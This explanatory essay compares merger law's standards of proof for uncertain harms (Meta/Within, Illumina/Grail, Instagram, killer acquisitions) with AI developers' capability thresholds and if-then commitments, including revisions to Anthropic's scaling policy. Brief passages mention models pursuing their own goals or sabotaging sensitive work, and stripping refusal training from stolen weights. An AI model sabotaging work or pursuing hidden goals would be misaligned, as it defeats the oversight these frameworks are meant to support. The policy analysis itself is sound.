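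Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, bans any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In *Brown Shoe* (1962) the Supreme Court concluded from the words "may be" that Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties". The Court added that Congress had not meant the law to cover "ephemeral possibilities". The government must therefore show that harm is probable, which is more than the European Commission had to show when it banned British beef.

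### A presumption based on market share

A year later the Court made probable harm much easier to prove. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge. The new bank would have held at least 30% of the area's commercial banking, and the two largest banks' combined share would have risen from 44% to 59%. The Court held that a merger of this kind is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that judges must block it unless other evidence clearly shows that it won't. The Court did not set a minimum share for this presumption but said 30% was clearly enough.

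The Court's reasons were mostly practical. Judges are poorly placed to weigh masses of conflicting economic data, and companies planning a merger need a rough idea of whether it would be legal. Congress had also worried about growing concentration when it strengthened section 7 in 1950, so the Court thought it could do without elaborate proof in the clearest cases.

Authorities now usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

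(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

A merger of two firms with 16% each would therefore add 512 points. Under guidelines that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department issued in December 2023, the agencies presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

Companies can rebut the presumption. The D.C. Circuit set out the usual procedure in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990):

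1. The government shows that the merger would produce undue concentration in a particular market, and the court presumes harm.
2. The companies produce evidence that the shares give a misleading picture of the merger's likely effect. The stronger the government's figures, the more evidence they need.
3. If they succeed, the government has to produce further evidence of harm.

The presumption only requires the companies to answer it. The burden of proof stays with the government throughout, so the government still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end.

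*Baker Hughes* also shows how easily market shares can mislead in a small market. The merging firms made drilling rigs for hard-rock mines and together had 76% of American sales in 1988, but customers bought only 38 rigs that year. One large order could move a firm from last place to first. The court allowed the merger.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar presumption in the Benzene case, but that one covered every carcinogen. The bank presumption applies only after the government has proved a fact about the particular merger. It also relies on a fairly well-supported economic theory that a few large firms will usually compete less than many small ones. How reliable a presumption is depends on how closely the proven fact is linked to what is presumed. The EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities from training compute, so its presumption depends on how well compute predicts those capabilities.

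### A company with no sales has no share

In October 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and makes virtual reality (VR) headsets, agreed to buy a small company called Within, which made the VR workout app Supernatural. The app cost $18.99 a month and had been on sale for 18 months. The FTC sued in July 2022 to stop the purchase. After a seven-day hearing, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the deal in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms Inc., et al* (2023).

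Judge Edward Davila accepted the FTC's claim that VR apps designed for exercise form their own market, although the usual test had not produced a reliable result. Economists normally ask whether enough customers would switch to something else if prices rose by about 5%. Supernatural had never changed its price, so no one had data on how its customers would react. The FTC's economist instead commissioned a survey of 150 users, but more than two dozen claimed to use all 27 fitness products listed. Davila had doubts about the survey and relied on other evidence, such as how the companies described the market in their own documents.

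The concentration figures also depended heavily on what the economist counted:

| Measure of market share | HHI, counting rivals on a list from Meta | HHI, counting all apps in the store's fitness category |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6,917 | 6,148 |
| Hours of use | 6,307 | 4,863 |
| Monthly users | 3,377 | 2,098 |

Under the guidelines then in force, a market was "highly concentrated" above 2,500 points, and five of the six figures exceed that. Supernatural had 82.4% of revenue on the first count, and that share alone contributes about 6,790 points.

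But Meta sold no such app. Its share was zero, so the purchase would have added 2 × 82.4 × 0 = 0 points. By this measure, the biggest company in VR could buy the leading fitness app without making the market more concentrated. The FTC was worried about losing a potential competitor, which calculations from current shares leave out.

Meta argued that the market was too young for the concentration figures to mean much. Davila agreed that the figures might miss something, since the companies were sacrificing profit for growth in the hope that someone would buy them. One witness called being acquired "the dream of almost every startup". But new apps had taken hardly any share from Supernatural, and he was inclined to think Meta had not rebutted the figures. He didn't need to decide, because the FTC lost on another point.

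### Would Meta have built its own app?

Lawyers call the FTC's main theory "actual potential competition". With no presumption in its favor, the FTC had to prove both that Meta had a feasible way to enter the market without buying Within and that its entry would probably have made the market more competitive.

Courts had disagreed about how strong the government's proof must be in such a case. One appeals court had demanded "strict proof", another had asked whether the company "would likely have entered", and the FTC's own past decisions had required "clear proof". Davila settled on a "reasonable probability", meaning a likelihood "noticeably greater than fifty percent". He thought the standard had to be high because the theory relies on a series of inferences, each based on the one before.

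Requiring the FTC to prove each link separately can have odd results. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Meta would have entered and a 60% chance that its entry would have increased competition. If 60% is enough for each link, the FTC wins, although the chance that the purchase does harm is only 36%. If the chances are 45% and 100%, the FTC loses, although the chance of harm is higher, at 45%. The size of the harm makes no difference.

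The evidence on whether Meta would enter the market itself was mixed. Meta had spent more than $12.4 billion on VR in a single year and had all the engineers it needed. But it employed nobody to design workouts and had no studio for filming them. It also had less reason to enter than most large companies, because a popular fitness app helps Meta sell headsets no matter who owns the app.

Since this was inconclusive, Davila turned to what Meta's staff had written at the time, and gave little weight to what they said once the case had begun. A strategy paper from March 2021 listed five options:

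- buying Within
- buying another company
- turning Meta's successful game Beat Saber into a fitness app, probably with the exercise-bike company Peloton
- giving outside developers more money
- doing nothing

Its authors thought that building a fitness business from scratch would be hard, and it wasn't one of the options.

The remaining possibility was a fitness version of Beat Saber. An executive had the idea while riding his Peloton, but he never commissioned the study that a consultant offered to do for $23,500. Davila found no further discussion of the idea between late March and June, by which time Meta was pursuing Within. Another executive described getting the game's makers to build a fitness version as a "perpetual white whale quest". Davila concluded that Meta probably would not have entered the market on its own.

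The FTC also argued that the possibility of Meta's entry had pushed Within to compete harder. Davila required evidence that that possibility had affected companies in the market. The FTC's best evidence was a presentation Within had prepared before Supernatural went on sale.

The finding on entry seems fair on this evidence, but the test gives companies a bad incentive. A large company that seriously explores building a rival product creates evidence that can be used against its later purchases, while one that goes straight to buying does not. Davila saw the problem and said he was not requiring written plans in every case.

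The FTC did not appeal, and Meta completed the purchase. Cernak (2023), an antitrust lawyer, points out that the court accepted much of the FTC's legal argument about potential competition, even though it ruled against the agency. In January 2026 Meta stopped making new workouts for Supernatural as part of wider cuts to its VR business. That doesn't prove the FTC right, since an independent Within might have run out of money sooner.

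### Harm to products that nobody sells yet

The FTC did better with Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. Illumina had founded Grail, a company developing a blood test for many cancers at once, and spun it off in 2017. In September 2020 it agreed to buy Grail back for about $8 billion. Grail began selling its test in 2021, while several rivals were still developing theirs. The rivals all depended on Illumina's machines, so the FTC feared that Illumina would favour Grail by charging them more or giving them worse service.

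The FTC ordered Illumina to sell Grail in 2023. That December the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that substantial evidence supported the FTC's finding of likely harm. The court accepted that companies were already competing to research and develop cancer-detection tests, so a merger could damage that competition before most of the tests went on sale.

The rivals in the Illumina case were already doing research and relying on Illumina's machines, so the FTC had to predict only how Illumina would treat them once it owned one of their competitors. In the Within case, it had to predict that Meta would start a project it had never seriously planned. The FTC's Illumina decision was also easier to defend in court, because the Fifth Circuit asked only whether the agency's findings had enough support, whereas Davila weighed the evidence himself.

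The Fifth Circuit still set aside the FTC's order because the FTC had applied the wrong standard to Illumina's "open offer", a long-term promise to supply Grail's rivals on equal terms. The FTC had treated the offer as a remedy that had to preserve all the competition that existed before the merger. The court held that the offer was part of Illumina's rebuttal, so Illumina only had to show that it reduced the harm enough that the merger was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially.

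An AI regulator that presumed a model dangerous after a worrying test result would face the same choice about safeguards. It could let a developer rebut the presumption by showing that its safeguards make severe harm unlikely, or it could require proof that the safeguards remove all the added risk, which few developers could provide.

In Europe, the dispute was about whether the European Commission could examine the deal. The Commission normally reviews mergers between companies with large sales, and Grail had none in Europe, so it took the case at the request of France and other countries, although their own laws did not let them review the deal either. The Commission banned the merger in September 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for completing it without waiting for approval. In September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction, and the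 Commission withdrew its decisions. By then Illumina had already spun Grail off again.

A sales threshold is a trigger for review, and like market share, it fails when a company is important for what it might sell later. Some countries have since filled part of the gap by letting their authorities call in small deals for review. In 2024, Italy used such a power to refer the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software manages AI computing, to the Commission, which approved it.

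### Suing eight years after the purchase

If early forecasts are so unreliable, an authority could let doubtful deals through and sue later if they turn out badly. The FTC tried this with Instagram. Facebook (now Meta) agreed in 2012 to buy the photo-sharing app, which had 13 employees and no revenue, for $1 billion. The FTC let the deal through that year, and two years later it let Facebook buy the messaging service WhatsApp. In December 2020 it sued, claiming that Facebook had bought both companies to protect a monopoly.

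Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025) reports that Meta won on 18 November 2025. The FTC had sued under the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation, so it could not rely on the "may be" wording of section 7. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the FTC had to prove Meta has monopoly power now. The FTC argued that showing a past violation that was still doing damage should be enough. Judge James Boasberg replied that this "might be a sensible statutory scheme" but that Congress had not passed it.

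By 2025 the market had changed too much for the FTC to win. The agency wanted the market to include only apps for keeping up with friends, but friends' posts now took up 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok, which had arrived in the United States in 2018. Boasberg noted that his 2021 and 2022 rulings in the case had not mentioned TikTok.

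If TikTok and YouTube belong in the market, Meta has about 30% of the time people spend there. That share was enough to presume harm from the Philadelphia bank merger, but it is far too small to prove a monopoly. Without YouTube, Meta's share is 54%, which Boasberg also considered too low, especially since it had fallen from 58% in 2022. An authority that waits therefore has to meet a much higher evidentiary threshold than before the merger, and then separate companies that have spent years combining their products.

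Boasberg decided only which apps compete now and whether Meta dominates them, so his ruling doesn't show that the FTC was right to allow the purchase in 2012. He did not decide whether Americans would have had better social networks, or advertisers lower prices, between 2012 and 2018 if Instagram had stayed independent. Studies that look back at technology mergers try to answer such questions, but nobody can observe how an independent Instagram would have developed.

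The FTC has appealed to the D.C. Circuit in its antitrust case against Meta. In August 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce and others urged the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. Meta relied that month on how few friends' posts people now see in their feeds, MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports. The FTC was still pressing its appeal on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

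### Buying a rival to close it down

Facebook kept Instagram and made it far bigger. A company can also buy a rival's unfinished product in order to abandon it, which economists call a killer acquisition. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma measured how often this happens with drugs in a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

A company that already sells a drug gains less from a similar new one than an outsider would, because the new drug would take some sales from the old one. Cunningham and her colleagues therefore expected companies that bought drug projects to drop those that overlapped with their existing products. They followed more than 16,000 projects begun between 1989 and 2010, and counted a project as overlapping if it treated the same kind of disease in the same way as one of the buyer's own drugs. They compared overlapping projects with ones bought by companies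 that had nothing similar.

Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years to run, as one would expect if buyers were protecting existing profits. The more innocent explanations tested, such as buyers wanting the scientists rather than the drug, did not account for the result. An estimated 5.3–7.4% of all the acquisitions studied were killer acquisitions. Such deals were especially common just below the size at which companies must notify the American authorities.

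This is good evidence that killer acquisitions happen, but an authority could rarely use it to stop one under the usual standard of proof. Even when products overlapped, about three-quarters of the projects that would otherwise have continued still did. An authority that knew only about the overlap could put the chance that the buyer would kill a project at roughly one in four, well short of 50%. The finding also may not apply to software, where projects leave no public record of trials and it is harder to tell which products overlap.

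### Weighing the size of the harm

Some economists and lawyers would let an authority block a merger that will probably do no harm, if the possible harm is large enough. A 2019 review for the British government, led by the American economist Jason Furman, called this a "balance of harms" test. To block a merger under British law, the competition authority had to find that it was more likely than not to reduce competition substantially. Furman's panel wanted the authority to consider the scale of the harm as well as its likelihood. The review noted that the five largest technology companies had made more than 400 acquisitions in ten years and that no authority had blocked any of them.

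Suppose a dominant company wants to buy a start-up that, if it stays independent, has a 20% chance of becoming a serious rival, which would be worth £10 billion to consumers. The merger would certainly save £0.5 billion by combining the two companies' technology. The usual test would allow the merger because it is 80% likely to do no harm. But the expected loss is 0.2 × £10 billion = £2 billion, so on average the merger leaves people £1.5 billion worse off. Blocking it is worthwhile if the chance of losing a serious rival is above 0.5/10 = 5%, which is the *C*/*L* rule applied to mergers.

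The legal scholars Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu made a similar proposal in *Nascent Competitors* (2020). They would protect young companies whose innovations seriously threaten a dominant firm, without requiring proof that the young company would probably have succeeded. They rely partly on the D.C. Circuit's 2001 ruling against Microsoft, which had tried to suppress the Netscape web browser before anyone could tell how big a threat it was. They also think courts should consider the dominant firm's motive, because the firm often understands the threat better than a judge can. Hemphill later served as the FTC's economic expert in the Instagram trial.

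The arithmetic is right, but authorities seldom have the figures it needs. If the rival would have been worth only £2 billion, the threshold probability rises from 5% to 25%, and the same merger should go ahead. An authority could therefore justify blocking almost any purchase by assuming the rival would have become valuable enough. Most start-ups also fail. If one in a hundred would have become a serious competitor, blocking all such deals would cost £0.5 billion per deal to avert an expected loss of £0.1 billion.

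Blocking deals may also discourage people from founding companies, since many founders hope to sell. In the worked case, that harm would have to exceed £1.5 billion to change the answer. It is very hard to estimate, but a rule that applies only to the most dominant buyers would leave founders with many other potential buyers.

The British government did not adopt the balance of harms, but the competition authority found another way to act on uncertain competition when it ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of short animated images, in 2021. It treated Giphy's effort to build an advertising business as valuable competition, even though that effort might have failed. This approach changes what the authority has to prove but not the standard of proof. The Fifth Circuit did much the same when it accepted that companies compete in research. The approach works only if the smaller company is already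 trying to compete, so it would not have helped the FTC show that Meta might build a fitness app.

### Easterbrook's error-cost argument

Frank Easterbrook, a law professor and later a federal judge, gave the classic argument for leniency in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He accepted that courts will make mistakes in both directions. If a court wrongly allows a harmful practice, the company can charge high prices for a while, but those prices attract competitors. If a court wrongly bans a useful practice, every other company has to avoid it too, and the public loses the benefit for as long as the precedent stands. Easterbrook therefore thought courts should worry more about banning useful practices than about allowing harmful ones.

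Critics such as Jonathan Baker, a former FTC official, reply that monopolies often last a long time and that courts can narrow or overrule bad precedents. Easterbrook's argument is also weaker for mergers than for the business practices that mostly concerned him, because an order blocking one merger doesn't forbid other companies to merge. And it depends on new competitors eroding monopolies, which a dominant company may prevent if it can buy each promising rival.

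Instagram's history offers some support for both sides. TikTok entered the market and took users from Meta, as Easterbrook would have predicted. But it arrived six years after Meta bought Instagram and had a wealthy Chinese parent company, so its success is weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could have done the same. For AI, Easterbrook's argument is most persuasive about harms that competitors or customers can undo.

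### New guidelines in America and Europe

Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, if a company had a reasonable probability of entering a concentrated market, the agencies will usually presume that its entry would have benefited competition significantly. That presumption would help with the question Davila never reached, but the agencies would still have to prove that entry was reasonably probable, which the FTC failed to do. The guidelines also don't bind judges. The Trump administration's new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept them in force in February 2025.

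The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports. They apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027 and include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

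The April draft acknowledged that market shares may miss a company's power in markets driven by innovation. *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, explains that the draft proposed also considering "dynamic competitive potential", using evidence such as research spending, patents and products in development. A company can have all of these before it sells anything. But these measures are proxies too, and economists have much less experience with how well they predict harm than with how well market shares do.

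The new guidelines also contain an "innovation shield", which works as a presumption in the companies' favour. Under the draft version, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines, launches public consultation* (2026), the Commission will in principle find no competition concerns in certain deals involving small innovative companies, including start-ups. Killer acquisitions also involve small innovative companies, so the shield's criteria will matter a great deal. If the criteria depended only on the target's size, a deal like Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which had 13 employees, would probably qualify.

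## Fixing the trigger in advance, as AI safety frameworks do

Courts, drug regulators and merger authorities mostly decide how to respond to evidence after it has arrived. By then a company has usually invested in the product, and anyone who dislikes the remedy has a reason to dispute the evidence. An authority can instead decide in advance which observation will lead to which action.

Planners have developed methods for doing this under deep uncertainty. In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave advised governments to adopt policies designed to change. The government starts with a basic policy and lists the ways that policy could fail. It then chooses signposts, measurements that would reveal an approaching failure, and triggers, the values of those measurements at which it will act. The prepared action may be a small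 correction or a complete rethink.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues extended the method in 2013 to long sequences of decisions, using Dutch water management as their example. Planners often know what conditions would defeat a flood defence without knowing when those conditions will arrive. Suppose a sea wall can cope with a rise of 50 centimetres. One expert expects that rise by 2060 and another by 2120, but both can agree that the wall will then need replacing. The trigger has to be set below 50 centimetres to leave time to build the replacement. If building takes 15 years and the sea could rise by up to 1 centimetre a year, work must begin when the rise reaches 35 centimetres.

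People who disagree about a probability can accept the same conditional promise, because those who think the condition will never occur don't expect to have to act on it. In 1988, for example, British ministers could have promised stricter controls on BSE if it ever appeared in a species that scrapie was not known to infect. Officials who believed BSE was only scrapie in cattle could have agreed to this. The death of a pet cat from a very similar disease in 1990 could then have triggered the controls.

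### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky set out the same idea for AI in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

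His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and few of those people want to. A model that gave expert advice to anyone who asked could greatly increase the number of people able to try.

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire. His example involves a person with a college education, about $50,000, six months and no specialist experience. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to make theft by terrorists very unlikely, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine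 its behaviour) can remove its training to refuse. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even store it.

Nobody can test this tripwire directly, since that would mean helping volunteers to build and release a weapon. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless microbe. They could also have a human expert act as a future model to find where advice helps most. In 2024 developers mostly used questions about biology and chemistry, which cost much less. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show whether it has crossed. Karnofsky therefore suggested acting when tests show that the tripwire is near, much as the planners would start on the new sea wall at 35 centimetres.

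Later that year, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
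- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and for safeguards that need long preparation. He left out fraud because banks would probably improve their detection after the first incidents, limiting the losses, which is in effect the trial and error that Wildavsky favoured.

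### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A tripwire is a capability threshold, defined by what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

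Koessler and her colleagues would use a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold. First, somebody decides how much added risk is acceptable. Analysts then model the steps from a capability to a harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A very simple model of weapons advice might be

added risk per year ≈ *N* × *s* × (1 − *b*)

where *N* is the number of serious attempts a year, *s* is the increase in each attempt's chance of success with the model's help, and *b* is the share of attempts that the safeguards defeat. The approximation works when the result is small.

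Suppose, for illustration, that a society will accept an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and expects one serious attempt every ten years, so *N* is 0.1. The capability threshold, where a model without safeguards reaches that limit, is then an *s* of 0.001/0.1, or 1%. A model that raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points would add a risk of 1% a year without safeguards, ten times the limit, so its safeguards would have to defeat 90% of attempts.

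If the true number of attempts is one a year, the capability threshold falls to 0.1% and the safeguards have to defeat 99% of attempts. Nobody knows which figure for *N* is closer to the truth. With a capability threshold, people don't have to argue about probability when a test result arrives, but whoever chose the threshold had to guess a probability, whether or not they said so.

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommend that companies write down a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They would use training compute only as a first filter. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, which seems right, since the public bears most of the risk.

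### What the companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable without adequate safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published the most detailed frameworks, and all three have since rewritten them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it also requires safeguards during development for Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach, and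 published a second document that relates it to new laws in California and the European Union.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under its first framework, in 2024, the company would choose safeguards case by case once a model reached a threshold. In February 2025 it added a recommended level of security for each threshold, and that September it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale.

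Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present version, 3.4, on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current filters, checks on trusted users and security, or improve on them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
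| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Apply those protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on the likeliest threats | The same, even for well-funded groups |
| Wide use in sensitive work, with some ability to sabotage it | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | The models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
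| Replacing all of a company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects, and publish the results | Neither powerful states nor the company's own staff can use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations in the last column. Until February 2026 its promises were firmer.

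### Acting because nobody could rule the danger out

Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. If the tests were inconclusive, the company therefore had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

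Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached this threshold. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model.

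In one of Anthropic's tests, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic put the margin of error at 13 percentage points for each group, so the model almost certainly improved the plans. But the volunteers did no laboratory work, and many people who can write a good plan could not carry it out. The trial also could not measure how many people would try to acquire such a weapon.

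The ASL-3 safeguards included filters that check conversations as they happen for dangerous biology and chemistry. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security measures, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The filters sometimes block a legitimate question, and the company pays for the extra computing. Those drawbacks are tiny compared with a pandemic, so by the *C*/*L* rule even a very small probability that the model would enable one would justify the filters.

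In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Less than a year earlier, Karnofsky had written that even the best models did not seem close to this tripwire.

"Cannot rule out" works well as a trigger for safeguards that impose little burden. But once tests can't rule out a risk in one model, they are unlikely to rule it out in more capable successors, so the safeguards become permanent. That is tolerable for a filter, but if the trigger required a halt to development, a company would have to stop as soon as its tests became inconclusive, and the halt might last for years.

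Anthropic was less strict about its threshold for AI research, then called AI R&D-4. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so the disputed judgement probably made little practical difference.

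### Vague thresholds and self-grading

Vague commitments are too easy for a company to keep. Karnofsky noted that OpenAI's original framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's to "significantly enabling" a non-expert. The vagueness mattered little while models failed easy tests, because they fell below the threshold however it was interpreted. Once models pass those tests, the company can choose the interpretation it prefers.

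Karnofsky wanted each tripwire paired with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, no practical test could reassure the developer, who should then assume a strong possibility that the model had crossed the tripwire.

The promised safeguards can be vague too. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the worked example above, safeguards that defeat 90% of attempts leave ten times as much risk as those that defeat 99%,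 and a company could call either level sufficient.

Precise definitions can also be hard to apply. Anthropic considers its current threshold for AI research met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In April 2026 the company clarified that the doubling refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

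Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applied the revised definition. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The data can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether the threshold counted as crossed depended on Anthropic's judgement.

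Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision about risk. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but can't block a release. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The FDA would not approve a drug if the company's evidence failed to persuade it, but nothing in Anthropic's policy stops a release on similar grounds.

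On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. That counts somewhat in the company's favour, because a company trying to avoid its own trigger could have waited for firmer data. A trigger based on forecasts also allows more time to prepare. But Zinner points out that the redacted material includes forecasts for future models, so the public can't check the basis for the decision. A company selling shares also has reasons to warn investors about risks and, according to sceptics cited in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), to make its technology sound impressive.

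### When a promise starts to bind

Anthropic has changed its promises several times when they were about to become burdensome. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The only insiders the standard had excluded from its scope were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting past the filters than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

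The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

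Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for capabilities that nobody had seen yet. It also argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

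Karnofsky foresaw the problem in 2024 and suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a developer that doesn't follow them is close to building a more capable model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used the clause when a reckless rival appeared, which makes its second reason much weaker.

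Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models are taking strong precautions, it will match them or delay. Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals' unreleased work, so they will rarely be met.

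Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

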